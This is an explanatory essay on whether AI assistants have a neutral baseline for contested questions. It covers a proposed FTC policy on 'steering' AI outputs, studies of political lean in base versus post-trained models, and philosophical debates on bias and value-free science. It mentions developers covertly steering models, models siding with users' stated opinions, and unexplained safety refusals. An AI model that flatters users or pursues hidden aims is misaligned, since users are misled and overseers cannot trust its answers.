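# Is there a neutral baseline for AI answers on contested questions, and may a regulator presume one?

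## What did the US regulator assume about AI answers?

Neutrality in AI answers is the question of whether an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok can reply without favouring a side, and of how anyone could tell. To tell, one needs a baseline: a standard against which an answer counts as distorted, biased or neutral. For some questions the baseline is plain. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, and an assistant that gives another figure is wrong. The baseline is much less plain for contested questions, on which informed people disagree, often because the answer turns on values. (Who counts as informed is itself in dispute.)

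This became a question of US consumer law on 1 July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business practices, released a proposed policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that people use AI assistants believing that the makers aim for the best possible answer, so a company that secretly designs its assistant for some other purpose deceives them. The argument works only if there is an undistorted answer for the secret design to depart from. Several critics of the proposal doubt that one exists where values are at stake, and their doubt is at least as much philosophical as legal.

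### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a base model, a large neural network trained on an enormous collection of text to predict the next word. A base model reproduces patterns in language and has little practical use on its own. Given a question, it may continue with more questions or produce text without stopping. In a later stage called post-training, the developer turns it into something that answers, takes turns in a conversation and keeps to a recognisable manner. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. Some developers also publish a description of the behaviour they want. According to the civil liberties organisation ACLU (2026), under OpenAI's specification, ChatGPT should not produce erotica or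 gore or contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence, and should give evidence from reliable sources when answering factual questions.

The operator's instructions come last. The operator is the business that offers the assistant to the public, either the developer or one of the developer's customers, such as a bank. The instructions may cover tone or subjects to avoid, and users usually can't see them.

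A company can therefore shape an answer at several points. Three advocacy groups point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that nobody can complete post-training without choosing which answers to prefer. The FTC objects only to some of these choices, which it calls "steering", meaning designing a system to pursue objectives other than those users set or expect.

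### Where the proposal came from

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, quotes the relevant section in its comment to the FTC. The section gave the agency 90 days to explain when federal deception law overrides "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". This wording assumes that there is a truthful output to alter.

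The Commission voted 2-0 to put its draft out for comment. In the press release (FTC, 2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers for their experience of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the draft on 7 July as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments were due by 31 July, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

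Even if finalized, the proposed policy statement would not be a rule and would create no new duties. It would tell companies how the Commission means to apply a law that already binds them, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 1983, the Commission has understood deception as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. The Commission took no position on whether steering might also be unfair, so the proposed statement depends on steering being deceptive.

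### The argument, step by step

The Commission argues that AI companies have told the public, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and budgets. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) quote this sentence in *Comments of TechFreedom* in order to attack it. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing lines the Commission relies on, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Neither line explicitly promises the best possible answer. The Commission infers that promise from the marketing as a whole and from what it takes to be the point of buying a tool that solves problems.

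The Commission then turns from the promise to what consumers expect. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the draft, the Commission reasons that consumers have learned to trust AI systems on education, health, money and personal relationships and mostly accept the outputs without checking them, so they reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. The Commission treats accuracy only as the default, and allows that a system may serve several objectives at once and that consumers will often expect it to.

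According to the passage that Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reproduces, a company will probably mislead users and break Section 5 if it steers its system toward "unexpected objectives", and so away from what users asked for or could reasonably expect. The Commission would treat the deception the same way whether the company steered for profit, to escape bad publicity or out of conviction.

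The Commission relies heavily on one example. It suggests that a company could be tempted to secretly train a model to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question", so as to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. The draft gives no sample answer, but suppose a student asks how many women sat in the US Senate in 1950, and the assistant says twelve because its developer wanted a more encouraging past. The true number is one. Hardly anyone would defend a developer that deliberately gave the student a false belief, with no warning in its marketing.

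The example is weaker as evidence. The Commission describes a temptation but does not name a company that gave in to it. The lawyer Sayyed (2026) writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the main factual support for the idea that companies train models to distort facts is a single news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He suggests that the agency use its information-gathering powers before it goes further. The example is also narrower than the theory it illustrates. It concerns a factual question with a known answer, while the Commission's account of how people use assistants extends to relationships, personal development and spirituality. If the student had asked whether the country owes compensation to the descendants of enslaved people, no record like a list of senators would show which answer was undistorted.

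The Commission treats state law as another reason a company might steer its AI's answers. It names Colorado's AI Act as a law that could push companies to adjust accurate outputs, and says a company that did so without telling its customers could not use the state law as a defence. It also invokes preemption, the doctrine that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but holds that the Act still overrides a state law wherever the two conflict, and that a law requiring a firm to deceive its customers obviously conflicts.

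A company may prioritise objectives other than accuracy if it says so truthfully and prominently. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the Commission does not consider a line in the terms of service sufficient, nor a single notice that later advertising overshadows, if the overall impression remains that the system is built to give the most accurate answer it can. The further the design departs from what people expect, the more conspicuous the notice has to be.

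The disclosure option weakens the claim that state laws force companies to deceive. If an honest notice cures the deception, a state law forces a company to deceive only when it also forbids the notice. Sayyed and ICLE both make versions of this argument, and ICLE adds that it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both it and federal law. The Commission could answer that an adequate notice would be so intrusive that companies under pressure from a state would choose not to give one. That may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't show that the two laws conflict.

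### Exemptions and an awkward footnote

The Commission's theory excludes refusals to produce content that the law does not protect, such as illegal material. It also excludes restrictions for cybersecurity, as when a developer stops its model from assisting an attack on a computer network. Finally, it excludes ordinary errors, including hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements produced by a language model. Such errors alone do not make a company guilty of deception, though it may be guilty if it understates how often its system makes them.

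Because the Commission exempts error, its baseline depends on what the maker was aiming for. If two assistants give the same false answer to the same question, one because the model is weak on the subject and the other because its maker trained it to, only the second maker risks action by the Commission. The Commission reads the marketing as a promise about aims, and it grants that the systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". The undistorted answer is therefore the one that the same system, with the same technology and budget, would have given if its maker had pursued only what users ask for or expect. Nobody has ever seen that answer, though for the question about senators one can say what it should have been. For advice about a marriage, or a verdict on a disputed episode in history, Sayyed argues that a well-designed system could give many defensible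 answers and that "the best output" is not a fact the Commission could find.

The other two exemptions are harder to square with the theory. A user who asks for something and meets an unexplained safety refusal has not had her objective served either. Sayyed calls this steering "in the same formal sense" as an undisclosed concern for equity, and complains that the Commission exempts safety refusals but condemns the concern for equity without any analysis of deception. That is slightly unfair, because the Commission does give a reason for exempting unprotected content. The ACLU quotes it as saying that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to output material that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech. An appeal to consumer expectations is at least the right kind of reason on the Commission's own theory, but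 the Commission gives no evidence for it, and the same reasoning could support other exemptions. The ACLU argues that unlawful discrimination in hiring or lending is not protected speech either, so consumers would not expect discriminatory outputs, and a company that removes them would deceive nobody.

In footnote 37, the Commission writes that good predictions and decisions depend on AI systems free of undisclosed ideological bias, but admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". It adds that a system forced to put a single ideological objective above everything else is biased. Sayyed replies that an agency should not base liability on a line it cannot draw.

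Taken alone, the reply would count equally against vague standards that courts apply every day, such as reasonable care and excessive force. A standard can have a blurred border and still have clear cases on either side. However, the clear case in the footnote is an extreme that few real assistants would come near. Developers typically pursue accuracy along with helpfulness, safety, good manners and legal compliance, and the disputes will be about how much each should count. A deeper difficulty is that a line between acceptable and unacceptable amounts of bias requires a zero point to measure from, and the footnote does not give one.

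### Why the premise appeals

Even critics of the proposal accept much of it. The law firm ZwillGen thinks the Commission has misunderstood how developers build these systems, but its *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) grants that the theory has "intuitive appeal" and asks who would not want accurate AI. Sayyed begins his criticism by calling the underlying concern genuine, since people who rely on an assistant for consequential decisions deserve to know if its makers designed it for ends materially different from those they expect. The think tank FDD's comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), ties the concern to the growing share of information that Americans get through such systems.

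In some cases the complaint is plainly sound. Szóka and colleagues, who deny that the FTC may police bias in answers at all, accept that a product recommendation shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. A user can object that an assistant's maker took money to recommend a vacuum cleaner without knowing which vacuum cleaner is best. Companies also sometimes adjust their systems in ways the public objects to once it notices. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after a backlash against what ICLE describes as "ideologically charged false outputs". ICLE concludes that competition and criticism correct such problems without a regulator, but the episode also shows that worries about design choices have some basis.

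The user is also in a weak position. A newspaper reader can usually find out the paper's politics and buy a different one. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax proposal gets one fluent reply, in private, from a system whose training no customer can inspect. It seems modest to require the company behind the assistant not to hide its purposes.

The vacuum cleaner case is easy to judge, though, because the customer's purpose supplies the standard. She wants a machine that cleans well at a fair price, and the payment has nothing to do with that. When she asks whether abortion should be legal, her purpose may be to find out what she ought to think. People who agree that the assistant should serve this purpose will still disagree about which answers do, so it is easy to establish that something was kept secret from her but hard to establish that the answer was distorted.

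### Bias needs a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased. A scale whose readings scatter on both sides of the true weight is unreliable but not biased, because its errors don't tend in either direction. Something is biased only in relation to a norm, which is the person's true weight for a scale, an equal chance of heads and tails for a coin, and the impartial application of the rules for a referee.

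The word "bias" can also be used without criticism to mean any tendency, and in that sense every system that learns from data is biased. An accusation of deception depends on the critical sense, so anyone who makes it relies on a norm, whether or not they say which one. Two people can therefore agree about every word of an answer, and about how the developer produced it, and still disagree about whether it is biased because they judge it by different norms.

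The Commission uses several norms interchangeably: the best possible output, the objectives users state, the objectives they expect, truth and accuracy, and neutrality. These agree in easy cases but conflict in others. If a user asks for a rousing speech in favour of a tax cut, a balanced speech would defeat their objective. A user who asks whether vaccines cause autism should get an accurate answer, which will not be neutral between people who believe they do and people who don't.

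Seven possible baselines have serious defenders or follow naturally from how people talk about slanted AI. The table applies each to the question of whether Congress should raise the minimum wage.

| Candidate baseline | What would make an answer biased |
|---|---|
| The untuned model | Post-training moved the answer away from what the base model would have produced |
| The facts | The answer misreports what economists know about wages, jobs and prices |
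| The correct moral view | The answer gives the wrong weight to the interests of workers, employers or customers |
| Balance between sides | One side's case gets more room, better arguments or warmer wording |
| Approval from opposing sides | Supporters of a rise think much better of the answer than opponents do, or the reverse |
| Accurate prediction | The answer's forecasts of job losses run consistently too high or too low |
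| Buyers' expectations | The answer serves an aim that a reasonable customer would not expect |

A single answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an answer includes the best estimates of job losses and wage gains, gives each side a paragraph, and makes no recommendation. It is consistent with the facts and balanced in one sense, but it leaves out the correct moral view, if there is one. It may also disappoint a customer who expected advice, and the base model might have continued the question with something quite different, such as an angry newspaper column.

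The vocabulary of the executive order and the Commission (alteration, suppression, steering) best fits the untuned model, because all three words suggest that a sound answer existed before the developer interfered with it.

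## Is there an unaltered answer that developers then distort?

The simplest baseline would be the model before post-training, the stage when its developer shapes how it responds. If that model gave honest answers and post-training replaced them with slanted ones, anyone with access to both versions could compare them and measure the distortion. Several critics of the FTC's proposal begin by disputing this account.

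### The engineering argument

ZwillGen argues that a language model has no natural state. A base model only predicts text, so a common falsehood is as good a prediction as a common truth, and developers have to do further work to get reliable answers from it. On this account, developers build towards accuracy and neutrality, so it makes little sense to accuse them of suppressing either. For example, when a model half knows an answer, there is no existing setting for how readily it should guess or admit that it is unsure, so the developer has to choose one. A bolder setting gives users more answers and more errors.

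Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation write that, in the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate when it matches the probability distribution of its training text. A model trained only on flat-earth forums would be highly accurate in that sense when it called the earth flat. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), in a comment that the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia joined, adds that a company's choices begin even earlier, when it selects the training data.

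The critics describe the engineering correctly, but their argument doesn't prove as much as they want. People design every part of a clock, and the clock is still wrong if they set it ten minutes fast. Similarly, a developer whose work made an assistant accurate can also make it less accurate.

Base models are also more accurate than the argument implies. A system that has learned some chemistry will predict text about chemistry better than one that hasn't, so base models come to encode a great deal of correct information. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI showed that the base model's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training weakened the match. OpenAI thus reduced a measurable kind of accuracy, apparently without meaning to. But it could measure the loss only because the exam had an answer key, so the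 standard of accuracy was the key rather than the base model.

The attorneys general go too far in the other direction when they claim that adjusting a model to comply with anti-discrimination law never makes it less accurate. Nobody can know that either without a standard of accuracy for the task.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

Political slant can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so the untuned model might seem the best reference point available. Researchers can test this idea where a developer has published both the tuned and untuned versions of a model. Most of these models are small enough for a university to run. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their untuned models private, so outsiders can't make the comparison for the assistants that most people use.

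An early attempt shows how easily the comparison can mislead. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the older GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the tests placed the chat models left of centre and the base models close to the centre. This difference does not prove that post-training creates the lean, because 42% of the base models' responses were unusable and their scores hardly differed from those of a simulated test-taker that picked answers at random. Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive.

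*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Across twelve scales from political science, the post-trained version scored 11% more liberal on average than the base version. But the base version got the most liberal score possible on one scale and 68 out of 72 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, a combination that hardly anyone would produce. It also strongly agreed with every statement on a scale of sexist attitudes, and without that scale the average difference between the two versions shrinks to about 3%. These inconsistent scores suggest that the base model was reacting more to the format of the questions than to their content.

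Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, avoided some of these difficulties. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They measured the probabilities a model assigned to answers A and B instead of interpreting the text it produced. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, so that a preference for the first option would cancel out.

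They tested seven pairs of models from seven companies. The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base version scored −0.15 on a log-odds scale where zero means no preference about China. Its post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from the company's home region, although the other three Chinese models ended up close to neutral or slightly against China.

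Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral. Some of the six are further from neutral than that suggests, since the lowest score among them, −0.73, means odds of about two to one against China. Another of the six, from the French company Mistral, gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its score means little. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions do not reveal.

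On domestic policy, the lean seems to begin earlier. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and the model at each stage. They tested it on 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions, and grouped the results into eight policy areas. The base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained versions, for instance towards a larger welfare state and against restrictive migration policy. Its lean was weaker, and in two areas it was not statistically significant.

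The training text also leaned left. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of it as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in four pretraining collections, and by 6.3 and 4.5 to 1 in two post-training collections. The models' positions across the eight areas correlated strongly with those in their training text. But the study covered only eight areas and included no experiment that changed the text, so the correlation can't show that the text caused the lean. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data on issues before the US Supreme Court.

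These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model's answers about a border incident and about childcare may have different origins. The choice of test also matters, even for models that answer fluently. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 75 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide to 66 models, and their answers leaned left. When the models voted on actual Swiss referenda, they agreed most with the centrist parties. If the measured lean can shift that much between two tests of the same model, a single figure for a base model deserves little weight.

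### The voice depends on the prompt

A base model may have no settled position to measure. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B 84 sentence openings to complete. After "Medicare for All would", the base version continued "be a disaster for the American people". After "Abortion access in America should be", it continued "a right, not a privilege". Each opening resembles the start of a certain kind of article, and the base version continued as that kind of article would. The post-trained version described the Medicare proposal and summarized the arguments about abortion.

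The post-trained version avoided taking sides on every political opening, so in this model neutrality in the ordinary sense came from post-training. The form of a question can also change a model's stance on the same statement. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models about each post in seven ways. They excluded from their results cases in which a model supported a post under one kind of question and opposed it under another.

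Base models also tend to agree with the user. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), three small base models sided with the user's stated opinion 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would mean that the opinion had no effect. In OLMo 3, post-training strengthened this existing tendency, raising the figure to 80% and then to 82%. ZwillGen asks how the FTC would treat a developer that trained the tendency out. Compared with the untuned model, the developer would have altered the answer. But there was no single answer to alter if the untuned model tells a conservative one thing about gun control and a liberal another.

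### What a lean in a base model would show

If better methods showed that base models lean left, then developers would not have introduced that lean in post-training, but this would not make the leaning answers neutral or true. The lean would depend on who writes for the web, which sites the company collected and what it filtered out. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found older models in all four quarters of a political compass, a chart with one economic and one social axis. They suggest that some models were more socially conservative partly because their developers had trained them on books, which tend to be less liberal than modern web pages. A developer could therefore change the politics a model has before post-training by adding old novels to the training text.

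Even if base models turned out to be neutral and the lean came from post-training, that would not show that developers intended the lean or made an error. As Bladon and Bent point out, a preference between countries could be a side effect of training a model to be helpful or harmless.

Treating the untuned model as the baseline also leads to conclusions that the FTC would probably reject. In Tam's experiment, the partisan slogan would count as the original answer and the even-handed summary as the altered one. If the pattern in OLMo 3 is common, a developer that quietly moved a left-leaning base model to the centre would count as distorting it.

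It is no longer clear where the base model ends. OLMo 3's developers followed the main round of pretraining with a second round on more carefully filtered text. Bladon and Bent set aside one company's published base model because it behaved as if it had already been trained on examples of instructions and replies. An investigator who wanted the model from before anyone shaped it would have to choose a point in training, but developers make choices about the text from the start.

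### The same system without the hidden aim

The FTC would lose little by giving up the untuned model as a baseline. The draft's test, as ZwillGen quotes it, is whether a company deliberately made its product give "a worse output in service of another objective". This test compares two finished products, the assistant on sale and the one the company would have sold without the hidden aim. Courts routinely make such comparisons. If a financial adviser takes a secret commission to recommend a fund, it is enough to ask what the adviser would have recommended without the commission, which requires no theory of natural advice.

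Sometimes an investigator could run the comparison directly. If a bank's standing instructions tell its assistant to recommend the bank's own credit card first, the investigator can delete that line and ask again. For a 2024 paper, Rozado trained one copy of GPT-3.5 further on about 34,000 passages of left-leaning text and another on about 32,000 passages of right-leaning text, and each copy moved to the part of the political spectrum he had aimed for. If a company sold the right-leaning copy as a general-purpose assistant without disclosing the extra training, the FTC could compare it with the original GPT-3.5.

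Such a comparison would show that the hidden aim had changed the answers, but not that the earlier answers were neutral. Most of the chat models in Rozado's tests leaned left to begin with. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, infers from the ease of such retraining that a left lean is not an inherent feature of language models, and the same reasoning applies to any other political position.

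The comparison becomes much harder when the aim shapes all of post-training. Suppose a developer told its raters to mark down answers that repeat stereotypes, and never disclosed this to the public. To say what the assistant would have been like without that aim, one has to say what the developer would have done instead. It might have given the raters no guidance and let them rely on their own views. It might have told them to reward accuracy alone and left them to work out what accuracy requires in an answer about why women earn less than men. It might have hired different raters. Each alternative would produce a different assistant, so how far the one on sale is distorted, and perhaps in which direction, depends on which alternative it is compared with.

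This is a general problem with claims about what would have happened. Philosophers who follow David Lewis assess such a claim by considering the possible world most similar to ours in which the condition holds, and similarity depends on which features one holds fixed. Everyone holds the same features fixed when considering the adviser and the commission, but the FTC would have to choose which to hold fixed when considering the raters, and on a contested question its choice would largely decide the case. Competitors' products wouldn't help it choose, because the seven post-trained models in Bladon and Bent's study had seven different scores on China.

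The FTC's best option is to rely on the developer's own judgment. Suppose a company's records show that its staff tested two versions, concluded that one gave better answers, and released the other to please a political ally. The company has then already compared the versions and judged which was better, so the FTC doesn't need to determine which answers were best.

The engineering argument doesn't refute this version of the theory, but this version covers few cases. It depends on finding such records, and it applies more easily to developers who doubt their adjusted answers than to those who believe them. A developer convinced that standard histories understate slavery's role in American wealth will regard its adjusted answers as more accurate, and its records will reflect that. Yet the Commission intends its theory to cover such developers too.

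### Older disputes about natural starting points

Lawyers had a similar argument about wages and working hours a century ago. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts the central case, *Lochner v. New York* (1905). The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a limit of ten hours a day and sixty a week for bakery employees. The majority saw the limit as state interference in a bargain that employers and workers had made freely.

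The economist and lawyer Robert Hale attacked this view in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923). A baker accepts long hours because he needs money for food, and he needs money because the law will punish him for taking someone else's food. The bakery's owner needs workers, and the law allows them to withhold their labour. The state had therefore shaped their bargain long before it limited anyone's hours. A new limit replaced one set of legal pressures with another, and there was no special reason to call the earlier set freedom.

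Cass Sunstein built on this idea in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein held that the Court's main error was to treat the market under the common law, the judge-made rules of property and contract, as part of nature. On this account, the judges used that market as the baseline for deciding what government could do, so redistribution looked like interference and inaction looked neutral. Bernstein disputes this history, and the Court of that era did uphold some laws that replaced common-law rules, including New York's workers' compensation scheme in 1917. The point about baselines can be sound even if the judges in *Lochner* were thinking of something else.

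The argument returned with search engines. Websites that had dropped in Google's rankings complained of bias, and some people called for a legal duty of "search neutrality". In "Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality" (2010), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann replied that ranking is the whole purpose of a search engine. Every ranking puts some sites above others, and web pages have no natural order for an engine to disturb.

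The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown agrees in "Algorithmic Neutrality" (2023) that a neutral search engine is impossible. He counts an engine as neutral only if certain values, such as political ideology or the owner's financial interests, play no part in how it ranks pages. But he argues that complaints of bias can still be meaningful. An engine may fail at its own aim, for example by systematically missing relevant pages on some subject, or values other than relevance may influence its rankings. People can identify either problem without comparing the engine to a neutral one, but they still have to argue about whether a particular influence is objectionable.

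In January 2013, the FTC closed an inquiry into whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services over rivals' services. The Commission concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them for users, and it declined to second-guess design decisions that had plausible justifications and evidence behind them. This was a competition case, so it doesn't settle what counts as deception, but it shows the agency declining to rule on the best design for a page of search results, which is a narrower question than the best answer to anything a user might ask.

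The European Commission reached a different result in 2017, when it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service. The Commission didn't need a natural ranking either, because it used Google's own standard. It found that Google had exempted its service from rules that pushed rival services down the page. Grimmelmann had proposed something similar for users in "Speech Engines" (2014), arguing that they can complain if a search engine deliberately misleads them about its own assessment of relevance, though they can't insist on a correct ranking.

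### Where training data differs from wages

Training text, like the wages in Hale's argument, was produced under particular arrangements, which affected who had the schooling and time to write, what publishers put online and which languages dominate the web. Anyone who calls the resulting answers natural, and treats every later change as steering, repeats the mistake that Sunstein described.

People who like a model's political lean can also mistake the average of its training text for the right answer. Neuman and colleagues argue that the liberal lean of language models comes from adding up trillions of words of human thought and is "not an error to be corrected". They concede that the training text is incomplete and unrepresentative, which is a good reason not to defer to its average.

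The comparison with wages fails in two ways. First, Hale was writing about the state, which could not claim to have stayed out of a market that its own laws had made, while the FTC's complaint is about a company. Second, the complaint is that the company broke a promise, and a promise can set a baseline even if no natural one exists. An employer who promises a baker $20 an hour and secretly pays $15 has cheated the baker, even if there is no natural wage for the job. Whether AI companies have promised anything so definite is a separate question.

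The other difference is that training text contains many statements that are true or false, whereas a distribution of wages is neither. If most pages in a collection gave the number of women in the US Senate in 1950 as twelve, a base model would probably repeat that number. A developer that trained it to answer "one" would alter the original answer and make it correct, as the Senate's records would confirm.

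## Can facts be reported without value judgments?

A second possible baseline is that a neutral assistant gives people the facts and leaves the value judgments to them. The number of women in the Senate in 1950, for example, is a matter of record, whatever a developer or regulator would like it to be. By this standard, an answer would be distorted if it misstated a fact, or if someone's moral or political aims had influenced what it presented as fact.

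Philosophers have long argued about whether scientists can report facts without value judgments. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defines the ideal as the principle that moral and political values should not help to justify scientific findings. He gives two reasons for it. In a democracy, elected institutions should set society's goals, and they can't do so if experts have already built their own goals into the findings. People also rely on findings in private life, where they should be able to apply their own values rather than the scientist's. Both reasons apply to an AI assistant that advises millions of people. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, recounts that the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois also defended the ideal by appealing to the place of science in a democracy.

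The philosopher Matthew Brown says that most specialists now reject the ideal, though the question is not completely settled. Their best-known argument concerns what people should say when the evidence falls short of proof.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make moral judgments as part of their work. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. A scientist should want very strong evidence before declaring that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but weaker evidence would do for declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive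 risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one when the two errors have different consequences.

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true, given the evidence. Suppose also that asserting it does harm c1 if it is false, that withholding it does harm c2 if it is true, and that the other two outcomes do no harm. The expected harm is then (1 − p) × c1 from asserting the claim and p × c2 from withholding it, so asserting it is better when p is greater than c1/(c1 + c2).

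Suppose two advisers read the same studies with equal care and agree that there is a 40% chance that a common food additive causes miscarriages. They disagree only about whether a false alarm or silence about a real danger would be worse. The first adviser rates the harm of a false alarm at 1, because people would give up a cheap ingredient for nothing, and the harm of silence at 9. Her threshold for warning the public is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, so she issues a warning. The second worries more about needless panic and ruined businesses, and reverses the two ratings. His threshold is 0.90, so he says nothing.

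A weakness of the example is that if the first adviser states as a fact that the additive causes miscarriages, she asserts something she thinks is probably false. Her values justify telling pregnant women to avoid the additive, but that is advice, not a statement of fact. The argument still works at higher probabilities. If the evidence made the claim 80% likely, both advisers could honestly believe it. An adviser with a threshold of 60% would state it as a fact, while one with a threshold of 90% would wait for more studies.

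Scientists often use a conventional threshold instead of choosing their own. In statistics, a common convention allows a 5% chance of reporting an effect where none exists. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such figures. A researcher who adopts the convention still accepts a particular balance between reporting effects that don't exist and missing ones that do.

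The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument, most fully in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Betz describes her example of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. If scientists conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, governments will probably impose strict limits and shut down some useful industries, but if they wrongly conclude the opposite, the public will remain exposed to a dangerous substance. Scientists also face such choices well before they reach a conclusion, for instance when they interpret ambiguous data or decide whether to assume that there is a safe dose. Douglas argues that ignoring the consequences of these choices would be irresponsible, so scientists shouldn't pursue the value-free ideal even if they could achieve it.

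### Reporting the odds instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet wants to know whether to give it to a pet monkey. The same evidence might justify vaccinating the monkey but not the child, so no single verdict on the vaccine could suit both the doctor and the vet, though both could use the same probability that it is free of active virus.

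Jeffrey's reply fits AI assistants well. Their developers can't know who will ask about the additive or what depends on the answer, so any threshold they train into an assistant will be wrong for some users. An assistant that reported a 40% chance would let both advisers weigh the consequences of a mistake for themselves. It could also ask what the user was trying to decide, which would be close to Jeffrey's other suggestion of making a separate judgment for each use.

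Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40%, and must decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all, including ones about probabilities. He was right that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. A weather forecaster can give a 40% chance of rain without first establishing that 40% is correct. But anyone who publishes a figure has to stop investigating at some point, and when to stop depends partly on how much harm a poor estimate could do. Jeffrey also admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. For example, physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

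Betz defends the ideal without requiring scientists to give a probability for every claim. They can give a range, say that something is possible, or make a conditional statement, such as one about what follows if one accepts a certain rate of error. If a claim is still too uncertain, they can weaken it until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. For the additive, they might say only that existing studies neither establish a link nor rule one out. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its guidance for authors distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a kind of statement for each.

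Douglas had objected that someone must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this judgment depends on the consequences of error. Betz accepts that some statements of uncertainty could easily be wrong, but denies that all of them could. He seems right, since researchers can be practically certain, for example, that the studies of an additive are inconclusive.

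However, weak claims are less useful. A pregnant woman who learns that a link is neither established nor ruled out still doesn't know whether to worry. An adviser who always gives the safest statement is judging that avoiding falsehood matters much more than helping her decide. Betz acknowledges the worry that such caution could lead to worse decisions, but says that critics have not provided detailed evidence for it. A reply to his paper, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC still needs to "translate" claims. For example, somebody had to choose the cut-off for "likely", which in IPCC reports means a probability of 66% or more.

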